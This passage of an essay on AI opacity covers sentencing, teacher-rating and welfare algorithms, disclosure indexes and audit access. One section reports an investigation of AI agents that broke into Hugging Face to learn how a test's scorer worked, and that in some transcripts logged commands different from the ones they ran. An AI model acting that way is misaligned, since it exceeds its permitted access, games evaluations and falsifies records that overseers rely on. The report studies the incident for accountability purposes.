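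This challenges the view that publishing a readable model is enough for ordinary users to understand it. It challenges Rudin's argument less, because an expert can still check what a readable model computes. The participants also spent only about ten minutes on the survey, and some misunderstood the question about the most important feature.

The case for a trade-off between performance and explainability is much stronger for data that doesn't come in tables. Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* holds that the two often conflict, particularly in neural networks. INSEAD Knowledge accepts that a black box may sometimes be the only feasible option for medical images, facial recognition and chatbots. Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had yet to find a high-stakes application that needed a black box. Today's language models can read a patient's whole medical file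 and answer questions about it, and nobody has a short list of rules that can do the same.

Even when a readable model is less accurate, that doesn't settle which model an organisation should use. Fazelpour argues in *Disciplining deliberation* that a formal trade-off between accuracy and interpretability doesn't directly imply a conflict between the values behind them. The bank's network might predict defaults slightly better than a readable model and still lead to worse lending if the loan officers can't tell when its data are wrong.

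### The principal-agent test

Cofone and Strandburg ask when the public should believe an organisation that says it needs secrecy. They treat this as what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal) who can't easily see how well the agent is doing the job, as when a car owner relies on a mechanic. Here the public is the principal and the organisation that makes decisions is the agent. This is natural for a government agency, and they extend it to private lenders and employers because the law already gives those organisations public duties, such as not discriminating.

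People and institutions can neglect mistakes that nobody notices and work only to avoid the ones that are noticed. A lender sees every loan that goes bad, but it doesn't learn which rejected applicants would have repaid. If it took little care to avoid rejecting good borrowers, disclosing its model would reveal this, so the lender has a selfish reason to oppose disclosure as well as any honest ones.

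Organisations often say that applicants would game a published model. Cofone and Strandburg reply that applicants can do this only if the model relies on a loose proxy for what it is supposed to measure, and if they can easily change that proxy without becoming better qualified. For example, if a charity wants employees devoted to community service and looks for a single ten-hour stint of volunteering, anyone can qualify in a weekend. Almost nobody will fake ten hours a week over five years. Accurate models are therefore usually hard to game. One exception is when the police identify members of a gang by watching its hideout, since the gang can move.

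Applicants may also respond to disclosure in useful ways. One might pay off debts and become a safer borrower, and another might correct a mistake that would have led to an unfair refusal. Cofone and Strandburg don't count either as gaming.

Those who hold this view answer the trade-secret argument by saying that society tolerates such secrets to reward investment. The reward is normally temporary, because competitors can buy a product, take it apart and work out how to make it. They can't do this with a loan model, whose decisions are scattered among thousands of applicants. The lender may also have got its data almost for free as a by-product of its business. The secret can then last much longer than the investment justifies. When a government has paid a company to build a custom system, the price already covers the investment.

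The test starts from a system's error profile, which shows how often it makes each kind of mistake for each group. Cofone and Strandburg want organisations to publish this, along with how many people in each group get a favourable decision, because neither figure helps anyone game or copy a model. If a system makes few mistakes for every group, they see little reason for suspicion, and its owner has the best claim to some protection for its investment. If it makes many mistakes of both kinds, there is little worth protecting and the owner should usually disclose how it works. Between these extremes, they apply a presumption in favour of further disclosure if one kind of mistake is much more common than the other or if the profile differs between groups. The owner can rebut this presumption with a good justification.

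### An invented lender

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B. For a trial period it approves everyone, so it can later compare its model's recommendations with actual repayment. In each group, 800 people repay and 200 default. A false approval is a recommendation to lend to someone who defaults, and a false refusal is a recommendation to turn away someone who repays.

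| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False approvals | 80 | 20 |
| False refusals | 40 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations | 12% | 12% |
| Recommended for approval | 840 | 720 |

The lender could truthfully advertise that its model is 88% accurate for both groups. But the lender would turn away 12.5% of the good borrowers in group B and only 5% of those in group A, and most of the undeserved loans would go to group A.

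The lender may not want to fix this. Suppose a default costs it €5,000 and a lost good customer costs it €1,000 in profit. Its mistakes then cost it 80 × €5,000 + 40 × €1,000 = €440,000 in group A, but only 20 × €5,000 + 100 × €1,000 = €200,000 in group B. From the lender's point of view, the model works better for group B. But if each wrongly refused applicant also loses €6,000, perhaps because she can't start a business, the total cost is €680,000 in group A and €800,000 in group B. The lender doesn't pay the applicants' losses, so it has little reason to look for them.

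Under the test, this profile would create a presumption of disclosure. If the lender objects that applicants would game the model, a regulator could ask why it tolerates 80 false approvals in group A, since gaming would only produce more false approvals. Applicants can't game the choice of training data or of what the model predicts, so the lender could publish those. If it fears competitors, it could show the details to an auditor who has promised confidentiality. The lender might still rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that it has much less data about group B and collecting more would cost more than it is worth. Cofone and Strandburg think the public or a regulator should have the final say on this, because the lender saves money by doing nothing.

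A skewed profile is weaker evidence of self-interest when the groups repay at different rates. Kroll notes that if a score must mean the same risk for everyone, and the measured outcome is more common in one group, error rates can differ for mathematical reasons. My invented lender can't use this defence, because both groups repay equally often, but many real lenders could. Cofone and Strandburg go too far when they say that identical profiles make it reasonable to conclude that a system is unbiased. Two groups could have the same error rates while the model penalises a smaller group within one of them.

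Most lenders wouldn't approve everyone for a trial period, so they can't count their false refusals. Cofone and Strandburg reply that lenders can at least estimate error rates from test data and publish approval rates. They also think an organisation that can't produce any error profile for an important system has failed a minimum standard. But approval rates of 84% for one group and 72% for another don't show whether the model is unfair or one group is riskier, so regulators would still have to investigate. For chatbots and AI agents, there may not be a fixed list of right and wrong decisions. Cofone and Strandburg suggest looking for consistent bias in one direction instead, but they don't work out how.

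### When secrecy is justified

Cofone and Strandburg accept that secrecy can be justified. A tax authority that published its exact rules for choosing whom to audit would help people cheat. When a more accurate method would be too expensive, a secret, gameable one may be society's best option. They also accept that a company with an excellent model may need time to recover its investment before competitors can copy it.

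Developers of large general-purpose models also defend secrecy on security grounds. According to *Brokerage in the Black Box*, companies worry that someone with a model's weights could retrain it to ignore its safeguards, and that publishing one system's source code could expose weaknesses in others. These risks are serious, since a company can't take back weights that people have already downloaded. The same paper describes secrecy as a competitive asset, so a company can have both an honest security concern and a commercial interest.

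A regulator can partly separate these motives by asking for less than full publication. The risks of releasing weights don't explain why a company would withhold its error rates or a description of its training data, or refuse to let inspectors test the model on the company's premises. Relying on inspectors or auditors has its own risks, though, because those whom the company pays may not want to find problems.

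### Opacity that disclosure would not remove

*Brokerage in the Black Box* disagrees with Kroll about what would happen if the secrecy ended. It attributes lasting opacity to the size of modern models and the way they spread information across many parts. It also cites research in which different explanation methods contradicted each other about the same output. Those contradictions are stronger evidence that the methods tested are unreliable than that no method could do better. Arora and colleagues' account of the Dallas question was partial, but it identified causes.

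The paper's claim that the predictions of such models are "non-reproducible" is too strong. A chatbot often gives different answers to the same question because the software picks words partly at random. Kroll points out that computers are deterministic and that engineers can build any system so that it repeats its behaviour exactly, for example by recording the random numbers it uses. This takes effort, especially when many machines share the work, but companies can choose whether to do it. Reproducing an answer lets an investigator change one thing at a time and see what difference it makes, though it doesn't explain the answer by itself.

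The two sides recommend similar remedies. *Brokerage in the Black Box* compares AI to medicines, which regulators approve on the basis of clinical trials and later monitoring, without a full account of how a drug works. It expects audits, certificates and documentation to serve the same purpose for AI. Kroll also wants testing and documentation, but he thinks they provide understanding, while *Brokerage in the Black Box* regards them as a substitute for it. The paper warns that such arrangements can preserve opacity, because whoever designs them decides who must disclose what, and to whom.

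The bank could avoid the problem by buying a readable model, but a hospital that wants a system to read scans may not have that option. If the only accurate system is opaque, the hospital can still refuse to use it, as Kroll's argument implies, but its doctors may then miss tumours that the system would have found.

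## What outsiders found when deployed systems were opened

Outsiders have sometimes obtained a system that an organisation was using on other people, or have gone to court to try. Seven such cases give some idea of what kept people from understanding these systems and what remained unclear once they had access. Four of the cases date from before 2025, though some have had consequences since. In most of the cases, the obstacle was secrecy. In Rotterdam, outsiders also needed months of skilled work, and in Amsterdam and at OpenAI they faced problems that access didn't solve.

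### Secrecy in sentencing: COMPAS

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with risk scores from COMPAS, which rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. The sentences added up to six years in prison and five under supervision.

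Loomis appealed, arguing in part that defendants have a constitutional right to be sentenced on accurate information. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, treated its formula as a trade secret, so he couldn't check how it had weighed the facts about him. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against him in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The judges pointed out that he could check the 21 questions and answers in his report, such as the entry for his 12 previous arrests, and could argue that the scores were wrong. Checking the answers would have let him catch a typing error but wouldn't have shown him how much the 12 arrests had raised his score.

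The court did attach conditions. Judges may consider the scores but may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Reports that include COMPAS scores must carry a warning that the formula is secret, that nobody has validated the tool for Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest it rates too many minority offenders as high risk. In June 2017, the US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*).

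The trade secret doesn't fully explain why the judges knew so little. One of them, Shirley Abrahamson, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court turned it down, which she called a mistake. Wisconsin also hadn't finished a study of whether the scores predicted reoffending there, although New York had done one. Such a study needs only the scores and the later criminal records, and the state had both, so it could have done the study without seeing the formula.

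Reporters at ProPublica, an American news organisation, used Florida's strong open-records laws to request two years of scores from Broward County, then matched them with later arrests. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, about 45% of Black defendants and about 23% of white defendants had a medium or high score. Northpointe replied that the scores were unbiased because a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

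Both claims can be true, for the mathematical reason Kroll mentions. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in group A reoffend, but only 300 of 1,000 in group B. A tool flags 500 people in A and 300 in B, and in each group 60% of those it flags reoffend. The tool has wrongly flagged 200 of the 500 people in A who don't reoffend, which is 40%, but only 120 of the 700 in B, which is 17%. The reporters could count wrong flags from outside, but they couldn't find out which parts of the formula produced the difference. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, Northpointe told them that the formula included factors such as education and employment, but it did not disclose the calculations.

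Julia Dressel and Hany Farid used the same records in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018). A formula with two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, was correct about 67% of the time, compared with about 65% for COMPAS. The vendor, by then called Equivant, replied that its risk score used only six inputs rather than all 137 questions in the COMPAS questionnaire, which critics had not known during two years of arguing about the tool.

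Like Rudin's three rules, the result weakens the case for using a secret formula at all. It doesn't reveal how COMPAS works, because two formulas can be equally accurate and still disagree about many individuals. The judges in Loomis's case already had similar evidence. Abrahamson's opinion cites a 2014 study in which a model using four facts about each prisoner did as well as COMPAS.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's reporters had kept too many reoffenders in one dataset, which raised the apparent rate of reoffending from about 36% to 45%. The mistake hardly affected the error rates that had made the story famous. Outsiders could find the mistake because ProPublica had published its data, but nobody outside the company that made COMPAS could check its formula in the same way.

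### Secrecy in schools: Houston's teacher scores

In 2011 the Houston school district began to rate teachers partly by a score from EVAAS, a program that belongs to the software company SAS. Roughly speaking, the program compared the progress of a teacher's students on standardised tests with the state average, and then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty:

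teacher index = (students' average growth − state average growth) / standard error

If a teacher's students fell 3 points short of the average and the standard error was 1.5, her index was −2. The district classed teachers at −2 or below as ineffective, and its stated goal was to keep no more than 15% of them.

The teachers' union and several teachers sued. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas set out their evidence in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The evidence showed that the district understood the scores no better than the teachers did. SAS wouldn't show its program to the district either, and the district didn't check the scores or pay anyone else to check them. The teachers' expert got far more access to the code than any teacher had, but still couldn't reproduce the scores.

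The expert said that he still lacked SAS's equations, decision rules and assumptions, so the experts had not had full access to the system. Even if all of that had been published, an individual teacher could not have recomputed her score without the test results of students across the state, because her score depended on them. The judge also wrote of the system's "house-of-cards fragility". The district had told teachers that it wouldn't promptly correct a score after finding a mistake, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's results.

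In May 2017 the judge refused to throw out the claim that the district had denied teachers a fair procedure. He relied on an earlier case in which air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over drug tests, and the laboratory had destroyed the samples before they could have them retested. However, he dismissed the claim that the scores were too poor a measure to be lawful, since the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". Teachers were entitled to check whether the program had calculated their scores correctly, even if the scores were a bad way to judge teaching. He also left SAS's trade secrets protected, but a public body that can't give people a fair hearing without revealing a company's secrets has to stop making the decision that way.

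The case never went to trial. The American Federation of Teachers announced in *Federal Suit Settlement* that the district had agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they couldn't independently test. Test results have since returned in a new evaluation system, which officials approved in March 2025, according to Community Impact's *Houston ISD Superintendent Mike Miles touts retention rate among high-performing teachers* (2025). Houston Landing's *HISD board approves new teacher evaluation system ahead of pay-for-performance plan* reports that students' progress on tests makes up 35% of a teacher's score and that the district planned to base many salaries partly on these scores, starting in 2026–27. As the union describes it, the settlement covers dismissal but not pay. Ohio still uses EVAAS, but the Ohio Department of Education's *Value-Added Resources* lists technical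 reports about it.

### Secrecy in welfare: SyRI and BOSCO

SyRI was a Dutch government system that combined data from different agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Several civil-society groups and two individuals sued the state. The government refused to reveal the risk model or the indicators it used, even to the judges, because it thought people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges therefore couldn't check the government's description of the system. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the Hague District Court held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, in part because nobody could verify how the system worked.

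Privacy First, one of the organisations behind the lawsuit, notes that the judgment is final because the government didn't appeal. Nobody outside the government ever got to examine SyRI. Its critics won because it was closed, and we can't learn from the case whether experts would have understood the model.

Spain's BOSCO case went further, because the claimants won access to the source code. BOSCO is the program that decides who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for open government, asked for the program's technical documentation in 2018, according to Observacom's *Spanish Supreme Court recognizes the right to access the source code*. The ministry that owns BOSCO refused to release the source code, citing intellectual property, which Civio called an excuse in *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025). In September 2025,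 Spain's Supreme Court ruled for Civio in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025). The court treated access to public information as a constitutional right that people can enforce against the authorities, weighed it against the ministry's objections, and ordered the release of the code.

BOSCO applies rules that people wrote rather than rules learned from data, so someone with the code can compare each rule with the regulation it is supposed to apply. If the regulation sets an income limit for a family of four, they can look for that number in the code. Secrecy is almost the only obstacle to understanding such a program, apart from the need for someone who can read code.

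The court's reasoning about rights applies fairly well to learned systems. A person who loses a benefit has the same interest in knowing why, whether a programmer chose the threshold or a computer fitted it to data. But source code alone would reveal much less. The bank's loan network would have a short program that multiplies and adds, plus the training procedure, and the code for a network that diagnosed skin cancer would be almost identical. An outsider would also need the weights and, to find out where any prejudice came from, the training data. Those data are often personal records, so an authority could object to publishing them on stronger grounds than intellectual property. A company may also own the model, as in Houston, whereas the Spanish ministry owned BOSCO.

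### The need for skill: Rotterdam

Rotterdam used a learned system to give each of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients a risk score, which officials considered when choosing whom to investigate for fraud. The consultancy Accenture had built the system. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, the data ranged from people's addresses to their mental health history and hobbies.

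Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, requested the system under freedom-of-information laws and then analysed it with the magazine WIRED. The city handed over the model and, as Feathers (2023) explains in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, accidentally sent the training data too. Outsiders had rarely obtained so much of a government's fraud model, but most of them, including welfare recipients, could have learned little from it because it combined 500 decision trees and used 315 inputs.

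The journalists rebuilt the system so they could run it, rather than reading its trees one by one, and then studied how its scores varied with people's characteristics. The training data showed whom the model had learned from and let the journalists test it on realistic cases. In 2023, WIRED reported that the system discriminated by ethnicity and gender. For instance, people who didn't speak Dutch well tended to get higher scores. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, told the journalists that the system was essentially "random guessing". According to Lighthouse Reports (2023), the two teams spent six months turning the findings into a series of articles.

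None of this required anyone to explain what an individual tree was doing. An outsider who can run a model as often as she likes can learn a good deal about whom it disadvantages, even if nobody could follow the whole calculation on paper. She needs to know how to program and which comparisons to make. Changing only someone's gender, for example, won't reveal whether the model uses proxies for it.

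Rotterdam had already paused the model in 2021, after outside auditors found that people couldn't tell whether it had flagged them and that some of its data might lead to biased results. The journalists added a measurement of bias against particular groups, which the auditors' report had not provided for the public.

### What access left unexplained: Amsterdam

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. From 2021 it developed Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. The city chose a model that adds up a visible contribution from each input, and limited it to 15 inputs, which didn't include gender or nationality. *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, shows that the city also assessed the effects on privacy and human rights. This approach is close to what Rudin and other critics of black boxes recommend.

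The first version still wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others. The city adjusted the weights of cases in the training data, and the gap shrank. When it piloted the model on real applications in 2023, the model was more likely to wrongly flag women and people with Dutch nationality. The city gave up the project. In response to a records request, it later released several versions of the model and data from the pilot to MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, which published their account in 2025.

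Neither secrecy nor the model's complexity can explain the failure, because anyone with the model could see how many points each of the 15 inputs added. But the share of women it wrongly flags also depends on which women apply, their circumstances and how many of them have made mistakes on the form. The model contains none of that information, so the city had to measure the share by running the model on real applicants.

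The case gives mixed evidence for the two theses. A readable and well-documented model was unfair, so disclosure doesn't guarantee a good system. But the people who had access measured the harm in a limited trial and stopped, which is roughly how Cofone and Strandburg would want an organisation to behave. Because the city released several versions, outsiders could also see what happened after each correction, which they could not have reconstructed from the final model alone.

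### What access left unexplained: OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software. An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running commands on a computer. Hundreds of these agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took at least a week after the first signs of trouble to realise that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI then agreed to an outside investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

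The investigators had no legal right to see anything. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out what the agreement gave them:

- They worked at OpenAI for six days, spread over three visits, on seven agreed questions about a fixed period.
- They received about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.
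- They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for more data, but they couldn't search the company's systems themselves.
- They couldn't run the model that was mainly involved. OpenAI said that it had locked the model away from its own researchers too.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and it allowed them to quote only thirty passages of the agents' original reasoning.

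The investigators concluded from the transcripts that the agents had broken in mostly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many agents had tasks that were impossible by the intended method. They had found another way to produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. Someone who had seen the break-in only from Hugging Face's side could hardly have guessed that the agents were acting on a mistaken belief about the scorer.

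Access also let the investigators test how complete their evidence was. OpenAI had at first given them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators raised concerns about this selection, OpenAI provided a much larger set. They then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. But in about 7% of the transcripts, agents had in places made the transcript show a different command from the one they ran.

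Once Wijk and colleagues had access, their main difficulty was the amount of material. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average were only one million, and a token were three-quarters of a word, someone reading day and night at 238 words a minute would need nearly eight years to read them all. The team had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, whose mistakes the team sometimes didn't notice for a while. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident, and say they can't rule out that it misled them. This problem isn't opacity in principle, because more staff and time would reduce it, but few outside investigators will ever have enough of either.

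The investigators read what the agents did and wrote, which is a different kind of evidence from the neuron studies. They didn't test whether anyone could explain the model's internal computations. Without the main model, they also couldn't change one detail of the situation to see whether the model would behave differently. The agreed questions didn't cover how its training had led to this behaviour.

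### How unusual these cases are

Systems that end up in court or in a newspaper aren't typical. Loomis and the Houston teachers had something to lose and knew that a score had counted against them. People who don't know that a model has harmed them don't sue, and journalists seldom write about a model that works well, so we can't infer from these cases how often learned systems are unfair.

Six of the seven systems served public bodies, which have to answer records requests and respect constitutional rights. The applicant whom the bank refused can't file a freedom-of-information request about the bank's network. Even public bodies often refuse to disclose their systems. Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023) reports that Dutch authorities have kept nearly all such welfare systems from journalists, citing privacy or intellectual property, and that only Rotterdam agreed to share its model at the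 time. A city that expects embarrassment has more reason to refuse, so the models journalists never see may be worse than those they have examined. Lawsuits probably bias the sample the other way, because people sue over systems that seem especially bad.

The selection also affects what we can conclude from the cases about the two theses. BOSCO is ordinary software, and the COMPAS, Houston, Rotterdam and Amsterdam systems were statistical models of tabular data, which specialists know how to analyse. Secrecy is bound to look like the main obstacle to understanding systems like these. Only the OpenAI case clearly involved a large neural network, and the investigators in that case didn't look inside it.

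Voluntary access may also affect what investigators write. Wijk and colleagues say they knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. The journalists in Rotterdam had less reason to worry about this because they had requested the model under a law that gave the city limited grounds to refuse.

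## How much developers disclose

Systems that end up in court or in a newspaper are a small and unusual sample. Developers also publish documents about their models when no lawsuit forces them to, and researchers have examined the contents of many of these documents.

### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, like those manufacturers supply with electronic components. In it, the people who made the dataset explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, and what others should and shouldn't use it for. A datasheet for the bank's old loan records could warn that they show repayment only for applicants whom loan officers had approved.

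A year later, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed something similar for trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A model card is a short document that describes a model's intended uses, training data and test results, ideally with separate results for different groups of people. A card for the loan network could report separately how often the network wrongly refuses native-born and foreign-born borrowers.

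System cards are long documents that AI companies publish when they release a major model. They cover the model and its safeguards, and mostly report tests for behavior such as helping people make weapons or deceiving users.

None of these formats requires an account of how the model computes its outputs. The bank's engineer could fill in a perfect model card and still be unable to explain an applicant's score. Some system cards go further. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 described experiments on the model's internals to see whether it recognised when it was being tested. But outsiders couldn't repeat those experiments because they didn't have the weights.

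The usefulness of these documents also depends on how much effort developers put into them. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face and found that most of the heavily downloaded models had one. Developers were most likely to fill in the section on training and least likely to fill in the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. Users could therefore often learn how developers had trained a model, but not how well it worked or where it failed.

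System cards are more detailed, but they are hard to compare. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examined what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish about whether people can catch a model misbehaving by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. All three report results, and the disclosures for GPT-6 Astra came with reports of a notable decline in monitorability, so companies sometimes publish unfavorable results. But Anthropic defines some measures differently from the other two, which makes it hard to tell whose model is easiest to monitor.

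### Three editions of the Transparency Index

The best-known comparison of how much companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities launched in 2023. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) lists encouraging developers to share more as one of the index's aims.

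A company gets one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators that it satisfies. Upstream indicators cover what went into the company's main model, such as data, labour and computing power. One of them, for example, requires the company to disclose the size of its training data. Model indicators cover the model's properties, abilities and risks, and downstream indicators cover how people use it and how the company monitors that use.

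Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe all three editions:

| Edition | Companies | Where the information came from | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Researchers' searches of public documents | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Companies' own reports | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Reports from 7 companies, searches for the other 6 | 41 | 95 |

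Changes in method explain part of the apparent rise and later fall in companies' openness. In 2024, companies could include new information in their reports, and they did so for 16.6 indicators on average. This was a real gain in disclosure, although some of it was easy, such as stating that they hadn't used human labour to create training data. The 2024 average also leaves out companies that declined to send a report, which may well have been more secretive.

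For 2025, the researchers kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones, and made some of the others stricter. A company could once earn a point by saying that its model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, though harder indicators may account for much of the drop.

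There is better evidence that some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not. Rankings are also more informative than scores, because all the companies in an edition face the same questions. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-last.

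The scoring is fairly careful. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. They then sent each company its results, and the discussions that followed raised the average score by almost 10 points. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, compared with 25 for the other six. Open companies may be more willing to take part, but a company that puts work into its report probably also scores better than an equally open one that doesn't.

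### What companies leave out

In 2025, companies disclosed least about their training data. The average company earned 15% of the points for basic properties of the data, such as its size and languages, and eight of the 13 earned none. The averages were 26% for computing power and 25% for how people use the model.

Companies were much keener to publish test results. Twelve of the 13 reported how capable their models were, but only two released the code and prompts that others would need to repeat the tests. None disclosed how much of the test material also appeared in the training data, so readers can't tell how much of a model's score came from solving the problems rather than memorizing the answers. Only four companies both tested their model for risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies disclose less about risk than ability because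 evidence of risk could help someone sue, whereas good ability scores help to sell a model.

They also think copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data. But these pressures don't explain why IBM earned all 34 upstream points while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. They conclude that transparency mostly reflects how much a company cares about it.

IBM's disclosure supports the view that opacity is a political problem up to a point, since it shows that a company can disclose far more than most do. It doesn't show that every company could do so with as little harm to its business. IBM put the total cost of its model at about $10 million, and it sells to businesses that want assurances about where the data came from. OpenAI has many more consumers among its customers and more to lose if competitors copy its methods.

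IBM's 95 points also don't measure how well people understand its model, because no indicator covers how the network turns an input into an output. Companies can earn some points by explaining that they lack the requested information or that a contract forbids them to share it.

Other checklists produce quite different numbers. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored the documentation of 39 models on 21 questions drawn from the European Union's AI Act, and the average was 64% of the maximum. This doesn't conflict with the Index's result, because the models and questions are different. But it would be unwise to quote either figure as the share of all information about their models that developers disclose.

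### New York City's hiring law

A company with a poor score on the Index risks only embarrassment. New York City has made some disclosure compulsory. As Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work for an auditing firm, explain in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, the city's Local Law 144 has required employers since July 2023 to get independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. Employers also have to publish the results and notify applicants. The main measure is the impact ratio:

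impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group selected most often

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 30/40 = 0.75. In American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Outsiders can't tell whether these low numbers reflect widespread lawbreaking, because the law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no report may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

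Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have found a reason not to publish them.

In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported on how well the city was enforcing the law. The responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's office reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out another gap in the law, which doesn't define what access auditors must have or what evidence they need. An auditor can therefore satisfy the law by calculating ratios from figures someone else supplies, without running the tool.

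### What each kind of access allows

An auditor of the bank's loan network could have four kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor can do | A question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Choose inputs and see the scores | Does the score change if only the birthplace changes? |
| Partial internals | Also see some of the calculation, such as certain neurons' outputs | Do any neurons respond to birthplace? |
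| Full weights | Trace, alter or retrain any part of the network | Which small changes to an application move the score most? |
| Documents and staff | Read internal records and question the people involved | Did anyone check the old loan decisions for prejudice? |

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. An auditor who can only send queries can prove that a model fails by finding a failure, but finding none proves little. Suppose she tries 3,000 randomly chosen prompts and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1 in 1,000. She can therefore be fairly confident that the model fails less often than that on prompts like hers, but a chatbot that has a million conversations a day could still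 fail in nearly 1,000 of them.

An auditor who has the weights can search for failures more efficiently. She can use the same calculus that developers use in training to find changes to a prompt that push the model towards a forbidden answer. She can also retrain the model briefly to see whether it still has a dangerous ability that its safeguards normally hide. Access to documents and staff lets her learn what the company tested and what it knew about the results. Casper and colleagues want auditors to report what access they had, because a finding of no problems means little if the auditor could barely examine the system.

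*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* is more positive about queries and treats them as the minimum for any useful audit. They provide evidence about the particular system, which a policy document doesn't, and they work with any type of model. The paper also says the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, but that is true only if the company gives the auditor the same version it gives customers and doesn't change it afterwards.

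More of one kind of access doesn't make up for a lack of another. METR's investigators had access to documents and staff at OpenAI but not to the main model. Researchers who study neurons in open-weight models can run any experiment they like on the network but usually can't see the developer's records.

### Comparing open and closed models

Companies publish the weights of some models but not others, which gives a rough test of how useful the weights are to outsiders. Weights are very useful for studying a model's mechanisms, and the recent neuron studies by outsiders all depended on them. They are surprisingly little help in learning how a company made the model.

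*What Carries Forward?* (2026) scored 41 model releases against 24 of the Index's requirements about pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Releases with open weights met 5.2 requirements on average. Fully open releases, whose developers aim to let others reproduce the model, met 16.1. The worst fully open release met 14, more than the best open-weight release, which met 10. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Without that information, outsiders can't trace a model's bias back to a source like the bank's old loan records.

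Companies with open-weight models average 50 points overall on the Index, against 35 for the rest. But IBM accounts for most of that difference, and without it the open group averages 39. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek all release weights, and all score below the average for the 13 companies.

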